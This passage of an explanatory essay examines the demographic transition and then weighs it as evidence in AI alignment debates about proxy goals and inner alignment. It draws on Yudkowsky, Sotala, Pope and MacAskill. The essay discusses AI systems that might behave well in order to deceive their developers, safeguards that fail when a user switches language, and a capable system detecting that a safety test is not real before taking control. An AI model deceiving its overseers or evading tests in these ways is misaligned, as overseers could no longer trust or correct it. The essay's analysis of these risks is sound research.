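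Vogl measured how much fertility rose in developing countries because people from large families made up a disproportionate share of the next generation. Where births per woman had fallen below three, the effect was about 4 per cent on average, or 0.1 births at a fertility rate of 2.5. This includes both what children learned from their parents and what they inherited genetically. The effect is much smaller than the 0.3 births per generation that Collins and Page projected, although they focused mainly on countries further along in the transition.

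Even 0.3 births per generation is slow compared with recent declines. Finland's fertility fell by 0.58 births per woman between 2010 and 2023. At Collins and Page's rate, selection would take nearly two generations to reverse that decline, assuming nothing else lowered fertility in the meantime.

In Kolk, Cownden and Enquist's model (*Correlations in fertility across generations*, 2014), fertility rises again unless new ways of life that reduce it keep appearing. Collins and Page accept that new technology or customs could delay the recovery. But they argue that rich countries already have reliable contraception, few child deaths and many women in paid work. They expect a growing share of the population to descend from people who had large families despite these conditions, so only a new kind of change could keep fertility down.

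Collins and Richards (2012) made a similar forecast in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*. They proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels, but fertility in most of those countries has since fallen. Selection for higher fertility may be continuing, but other influences have easily outweighed it.

### Groups that keep their children

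A high-fertility group could also grow through upbringing, even if genes make no difference. Arenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, explain why this would not necessarily make the whole population grow. If nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group grows only when

daughters per woman × share of daughters who keep the habit > 1

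With 1.2 daughters per woman, more than 83 per cent must keep the habit. With three, just over a third is enough.

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and the rest have 0.33. In the first group, 80 per cent of daughters keep the group's habits, and in the second, 25 per cent adopt them. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes are strongly related, and the high-fertility group is well above replacement. Yet the total population eventually shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation, because too many daughters leave that group.

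High-fertility groups may also start having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and fertility was falling in every group. Among both religious and non-religious women in the United States, completed family size was about 20 per cent smaller for those born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who were religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

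Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, are more optimistic about population growth. In their model, groups that have many children and retain most of them as members become a larger share of the population, until the total population rises. In their simulation of the world over ten generations, Muslims become the largest religious tradition.

*You can make future population decline* (2026), a post on an economics blog, objects that in Galiani and Sosa's model, the American population shrinks when they divide it by race but grows when they divide it by religion. For race, they used fertility rates from 2023, most of them below replacement. For religion, they used the number of children women had by the end of their childbearing years (3.4 for Mormons, for example), which reflects higher birth rates from earlier decades.

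That is a serious flaw, but the way a model divides the population can matter even when the data are consistent. Suppose women have 0.9 daughters on average, and daughters have children at the same rate as their mothers. If all groups are alike, the population falls to about a third of its size in ten generations. If instead a tenth of women have 1.8 daughters and the rest have 0.8, the average still starts at 0.9, but after ten generations the population is about 36 times as large. A forecast could therefore be badly wrong if it misses a small, stable group with many children, or just as wrong if it assumes the group will keep its birth rate and its members for all ten generations, or 280 years.

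### The record so far

No country with good long-term records has yet returned from very low fertility to replacement and stayed there. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) cites a count by Geruso and Spears of 24 countries where women's average lifetime births fell below 1.9. No later generation in any of them reached 2.1. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, but this raised annual birth rates only briefly and did not change how many children women had over their lives.

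Temporary recoveries are more common. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) tested forecasts made from 2006 data against the next fifteen years. In that period, Japan's fertility rose and then fell almost back to where it had started. American fertility had been rising towards replacement before 2006, but then fell for most of the period. Most of the models wrongly predicted a decline in Kazakhstan, where a recovery was already under way. Births per woman there rose from about 1.8 in 1999 to more than three by 2021, partly because many ethnic Russians, who had smaller families, had left.

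*Is low fertility really economic threat*, from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, reports that more developed countries now tend to have lower fertility. Some demographers had expected economic and social development to raise fertility again in the richest countries, but births have fallen steeply even in the Nordic countries, which many had seen as models for combining work and family.

In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson doubts that selection will soon reverse the decline, because it did not do so over the past few centuries or during the decline of Greece and Rome. The ancient comparison is weak because there is little evidence about ordinary families. If the Danish twin results apply more widely, selection on family size may also have had little genetic variation to act on before the transition. His point about recent centuries is stronger, though selection might have been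 too slow to offset such large changes.

Small communities could eventually reverse the decline, but it would take a long time. More than 400,000 Amish live in the United States, and their number has been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate they would equal today's American population in a little under 200 years. They would have to keep having large families and keep most of their children in the community, even as farmland became scarce and more of them had to find other work.

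The timing of any recovery in fertility would strongly affect the long-run population. Spears and colleagues calculate that if the world started returning to replacement fertility in 2125, its population would eventually settle at about 8 billion. If the return started fifty years later, the population could settle at 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen first.

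## What do arguments about AI draw from this history?

Writers on AI safety cite the fertility decline as a case where a selection process produced minds that pursue something other than what it selected for. The history supports that claim, but it only partly supports AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's more specific claim that this divergence came late and in one fast burst. It doesn't show how likely AI systems are to diverge similarly, and it can support two quite different lessons about testing them.

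### The analogy

Developers build a modern AI system by starting with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and scoring its output on a vast set of examples. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Developers do not write out the system's behaviour line by line, and nobody specifies what the finished system will aim at, if it aims at anything.

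Natural selection also keeps whatever works, and it left humans with proxy motives, such as desires for sex, status and children, rather than a desire for genetic fitness. When conditions changed, people still followed these motives but had fewer children.

Something similar could happen when an AI system is trained. Suppose developers reward a system only for correct answers, and in training the correct answer is always the one that most experts give. One system might learn to aim for the correct answer, and another for the answer most experts give. Both score equally well, so training doesn't favour either, but the second system will repeat the experts' mistake on questions where most of them are wrong. AI researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the system's own aim differs from the one its training rewarded.

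Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 16, he argues that even thorough training on an exact target does not make a system pursue that target in new conditions. His main evidence is humans, the only case he knows of where such a process produced general intelligence.

### A late break in one fast burst

In point 15, Yudkowsky writes that people kept serving genetic fitness after they took up farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. They stopped later, when they gained a lot of new technology, including contraception, in a burst that was very fast compared with natural selection. They also reflected more on themselves and were shaped more by culture, and many of the conditions that had tied their motives to fitness failed together. He expects AI systems that gain ability quickly to break many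 of their developers' assumptions at once.

Yudkowsky's account already includes changes in people's surroundings. He does not claim that people's brains improved in the eighteenth century, so the evidence that births fell without any change in innate ability does not refute him. But that evidence does mean that "capability" in his argument must refer to what a whole civilisation can do.

The divergence certainly came late. On his 50,000-year scale, French births began to fall after 99.5 per cent of the time had passed. People had limited births earlier, through late marriage in Europe and infanticide in Japan, but no lasting national decline followed.

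The burst was also fast compared with natural selection, which can do little in nine generations. By human standards, though, it was gradual and came at different times in different countries. Births began to fall in France more than two centuries before they did in Ethiopia, and Denmark's decline alone took nearly a century. This timing matters for the analogy because a change that reaches one country a century before its neighbours gives the neighbours some warning.

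Contraception is the weakest part of the claim, since French couples were already having fewer children, mostly by using withdrawal, long before rubber condoms went on sale. Yudkowsky names it as only one technology among several, so his argument doesn't depend on it. But it is hard to name another new technology that set off the fertility decline in rural France.

The evidence for the influence of culture is better. Births fell earlier in French-speaking Belgian villages than in similar Dutch-speaking ones, and soap operas reduced births in Brazil. These cases show that new ideas changed behaviour, but not that culture had become a stronger influence. The Church's condemnation of withdrawal was also a cultural influence, and it had helped keep families large. Nobody has measured whether self-reflection increased.

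The old conditions also ended at different times. In Britain, deaths began to fall about ninety years before births did, while in France, births fell when many children were still dying. Births could still fall suddenly if, as in Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, the fall needed two changes and one came decades after the other.

### Birth rates and sperm banks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, they answer the objection that most people still care about having children. They point out that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, and that in the most industrialised regions the number fell from between three and four to two or fewer. They add that people compete much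 harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors.

The fall in birth rates is the weaker half of this argument. Malani and Jacob estimate that more than a third of the world's fall in births since 1950 only offset better child survival. A falling average is also weak evidence about fitness, because fitness is measured relative to the rest of the population.

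Sperm banks are closer to the right test, because they show how many children a person's circumstances would allow. Dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment* mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children. Only a few men could have that many, since demand for donated sperm is limited, but hardly anyone is competing for the opportunity.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a safe treatment that replaces the DNA in every cell of a child's body with other molecular machinery, preventing all illness and leaving the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted with it, although it would end their line of DNA. They conclude that people care about children and families rather than genes.

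*The evolution argument sucks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that selection acts on inherited traits, not on particular molecules. An animal could easily carry extra copies of its DNA in every cell without becoming any fitter. On this view, parents whose treated children still inherited their traits would pass on their genes in the sense that matters. History can't settle the question, because parents have always passed on their traits and their DNA together.

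### What people did and what they wanted

Yudkowsky's point 15 implies that at some date people began to leave fewer descendants than they could have. Point 16 is about motives, and implies that people never aimed at genetic fitness, even when they were having as many descendants as they could. Demographic records can test the first claim, which is about behaviour, but they reveal little about motives. A parish register from 1700 may show that a woman had eight children, but not whether she wanted many descendants or had no reliable way to avoid pregnancy.

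Either claim could be true without the other. If conditions had never changed, motives that did not aim at fitness might have kept producing descendants indefinitely. A couple who wanted as many descendants as possible might stop at two children because they believed, wrongly on the Uppsala evidence, that two well-educated children would give them more great-grandchildren than six. Better information would correct that couple's mistake, but it would not give a couple who simply wanted two children a reason to have six. For the same reason, making an AI system more capable might correct its mistakes but would not correct a wrong aim.

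Some people have come close to aiming at fitness. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) cites nobles who cared about their bloodlines and the old command to be fruitful and multiply. But people can want an heir without wanting as many descendants as possible. The Italian patricians who kept their younger sons unmarried did so to protect the family's property, even though it meant fewer descendants.

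Most human motives have survived the change in conditions well. The blogger Dynomight scored how strongly modern people still pursue seven aims that served their ancestors' reproduction. The average was 8.2 out of 10, with status at 10, parenting at 7, and friendship and family ties at 6. Dynomight admits to making up the numbers, but the general conclusion is plausible. People still want much the same things but, as in Kaplan's model, pursuing them no longer leads to as many descendants as they could have.

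### Success by other measures

Other writers deny that selection failed with humans. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans may do this astonishingly well if they spread to other stars. Cannell counts copies of human genes, and writes that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants. But the absence of such ruins could also mean that no earlier species became intelligent enough to build them.

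A critic replied to Cannell that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to population size. Suppose people with a certain gene always raise 10 per cent more surviving children than people without it, but the gene also harms everyone nearby. Once everybody carries it, each person leaves only 0.9 surviving children, so the population shrinks by a tenth every generation. Selection therefore does not favour large populations as such, and the size of the human population doesn't show that selection gave humans the aim of spreading their genes.

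Cannell answered that selection also works between groups and species, so a gene like this one eventually dies out with its carriers. The critic accepted that this happens but thought it was far weaker than selection within a species. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a later dialogue with Cannell, much of the disagreement is about whether the question concerns individual people, few of whom try to spread their genes as widely as possible, or humanity as a whole, which has a very large population.

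Developers want AI systems to do what they were built to do. Systems could be numerous and long-lasting while doing something else, so neither numbers nor survival is the right measure for the comparison with AI. Survival is also useful for almost any aim, so a species that lasts may have any of many aims.

Cannell's better point is that selection is still going on and will favour people who consciously want descendants if other motives stop producing children. So far, selection has been too slow to stop births from falling. The nearest equivalent for AI would be continuing to train systems after release, which would protect people only if the training corrected problems faster than they caused harm.

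### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala (2023) argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that the analogy misdescribes selection. Peppered moths in England were mostly light-coloured until soot blackened the cities. Birds could then spot light moths more easily, and dark ones became common. When the air got cleaner, light moths became common again. Selection favoured one colour and then the other, and fitness only measures how strongly it favoured each at the time.

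Sotala argues that selection favoured particular traits in humans, such as caring about one's children, rather than training them to pursue fitness. Most people still have these traits, and Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them. Developers usually keep their training target fixed, so an AI system might stay closer to its target than humans have.

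A commenter answered that the moths' colour did not change at random. Selection favoured whichever colour helped them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe the lasting target better than any colour does. The tactics that AI training rewards can shift in a similar way. When a game-playing system trains against copies of itself, a tactic may succeed early on and fail once the copies learn to counter it, although the goal is still to win.

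In reply, Sotala separates a weak version of the argument from a strong one. Sotala accepts the weak version, which is that a motive keeps operating when its consequences change, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Sotala rejects the strong version, which is that behaviour in new conditions will probably become unrecognisable. The commenter thought the weak version was worrying enough.

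The demographic record gives some support to both of them. Most people in low-fertility countries still become parents, so the motive has not disappeared. But it can still be too weak to sustain a population. At South Korea's rate of about 0.8 births per woman, each generation is less than 40 per cent of the size of the one before.

Sotala also disputes the timing, because people could limit the size of their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. Of 141 births that anthropologists recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 ended in infanticide. Foragers also tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can do useful work sooner. Sotala therefore takes up Robin Hanson's suggestion that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers.

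These cases show that people have long been willing to limit their families, but not that doing so used to leave them with fewer descendants. A forager who abandons a newborn may save an older child whom she still has to carry and feed. A well-off couple who stop at two children today seldom have to choose between one child's survival and another's.

### How training differs from selection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human case happened for reasons that do not apply to AI. Genes only set up a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. Pope calculates that even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. For most of the history of life, nearly all that learning was lost at death. When humans began to pass some of it on through culture, their abilities grew much faster. If only one part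 in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss to recover from, because developers adjust the system's network directly.

Pope also denies that history offers an example of a trained mind moving to new conditions. Each person learns from birth in the surroundings of their own time, so a Thai woman in 1990 had not been trained in her great-grandmother's world and then moved to a new one. The smaller families of migrants' daughters fit this account. But adults changed too, as East Germans who had grown up under the old system did after reunification. Pope answers that people keep learning all their lives, which makes it hard to say when a person's training ends.

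*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence altogether, since the same rule would exclude most historical comparisons. Pope's explanation does make it less likely that AI will repeat the human leap in ability for the same reason humans made it, but it leaves open whether training produces proxy motives in some other way.

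Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly but do not find this reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that natural selection had to fit its results into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive. They suggest that making people genuinely friendly took fewer genes than encoding complete instructions for when to fake friendliness. A model trained by gradient descent can store far more, so it could learn how friendly people talk without becoming friendly.

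The philosopher William MacAskill made a more practical criticism in his 2025 review of the book. He pointed out that nobody was trying to make humans pursue fitness in unfamiliar conditions, but developers are trying to do the equivalent with AI. They can observe a system in many settings, including some designed to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in detail, partly inspect its workings, and train away any tendency to seek power.

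Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that the book uses evolution only to support the first step of its argument, which is that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that some complications are hard to find and fix, and that others appear only after a system has reflected at length, corrected itself or built new AI systems. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar case in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He adds that present fixes tend to be shallow. For example, a safeguard may fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

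If Gillen is right, the history of fertility supports much less of the argument than many readers suppose. It supports the first step, but the premises about hidden complications need other evidence. MacAskill, in his answer to Bensinger, agreed that the risk of an AI takeover is serious, but asked how anyone can be so confident that current safety work, even with help from AI, will not be enough.

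The 2026 post goes further and proposes dropping the comparison. It grants that a broad analogy may have been among the best evidence available in 2005, but argues that researchers can now train a system and observe how it behaves in unfamiliar settings, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than a comparison with evolution. The post accepts only that a selection process *can* produce something whose goals differ from the selection criterion. Its case for direct evidence is strong for present systems, but the dispute is mostly about systems more capable than any researchers can yet test.

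The post also argues that genes may not be able to specify anything as abstract as genetic fitness in an adult brain. If so, selection's failure to do it is weak evidence about training, which adjusts a network directly. Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) weakens this argument. Social status is also abstract and varies between societies, yet people reliably learn to recognise it and want it. Tyre's example is encouraging evidence that an aim can last, but selection gave people this aim without anybody choosing it.

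### What to expect from tests of weaker systems

Developers want to find faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. Yudkowsky's lesson from this history is that many serious faults will stay hidden until a system is highly capable. His clearest example is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers, which it can't do until it understands its own situation. The other possible lesson is that faults can appear at any level of capability, once the setting differs enough from training.

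| Test | If faults need high capability | If faults need only a changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system, familiar setting | no fault | no fault |
| Weak system, very unfamiliar setting | no fault | fault |
| Highly capable system, familiar setting | fault | no fault |
| Highly capable system, very unfamiliar setting | fault | fault |

The two middle rows have different implications for testing. If faults appear only in highly capable systems, weak systems will pass even the strangest tests, so their passing should not reassure anyone. If a changed setting is enough to cause faults, testers should find many of them by varying the setting widely, and a weak system's passing is somewhat reassuring.

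Human history has rough equivalents of both middle rows. Migrants, East Germans and the Hutterites all came to have fewer children as their surroundings changed, with no change in innate ability. The Amish live within a highly capable civilisation but have kept much of their old way of life and their large families. Both cases support the lesson about changed settings. A commenter on Dynomight's essay gives the example of birds that neglect their own eggs to sit on huge fake ones, which also supports this lesson because the mistake takes no great intelligence.

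There were also early signs, as this lesson would predict. A careful observer in 1750 could have noticed that French dukes, Genevan patricians and Italian Jews were having fewer children than their neighbours. But this would have been hard to interpret, because having fewer heirs might have benefited some of these families' descendants, and most of their neighbours were not copying them. The choice of measure could also mislead an observer, since surviving children reached a world record in 1963, two centuries after births began to fall in France.

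Yet the two lessons overlap, because people created their new surroundings themselves. Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin" that the same is true of AI, since becoming more intelligent is itself a drastic change of setting that opens up options a weaker system never had. Testers can put a weak system in unfamiliar settings, but not in ones that only a strong system could create.

One historical case is not enough to settle how much weight each lesson deserves. It shows that selection can produce minds with aims other than genetic fitness, but not how often this happens. Someone who considered every failure rate equally likely would expect a rate of one half, and would raise that to two thirds after seeing one failure. The fertility declines of nearly 200 countries do not count as 200 separate cases, because they involve one species, with much the same motives, in surroundings that changed in related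 ways. Yudkowsky gives the human case great weight because it is the only one that produced general intelligence, which makes it more relevant but does not increase the number of cases.

The evidence is therefore stronger for proxy motives, which other animals also have, than for a late and sudden break, for which humans are the only example. Researchers can test the remaining questions more directly in AI than in people, by putting weak and strong systems in the same setting and then moving each to a new one. The hardest setting to reproduce is one where a system has a real chance of taking control from its developers. A system capable enough to take control may detect that a safe imitation is not real, and a real test would be too dangerous.
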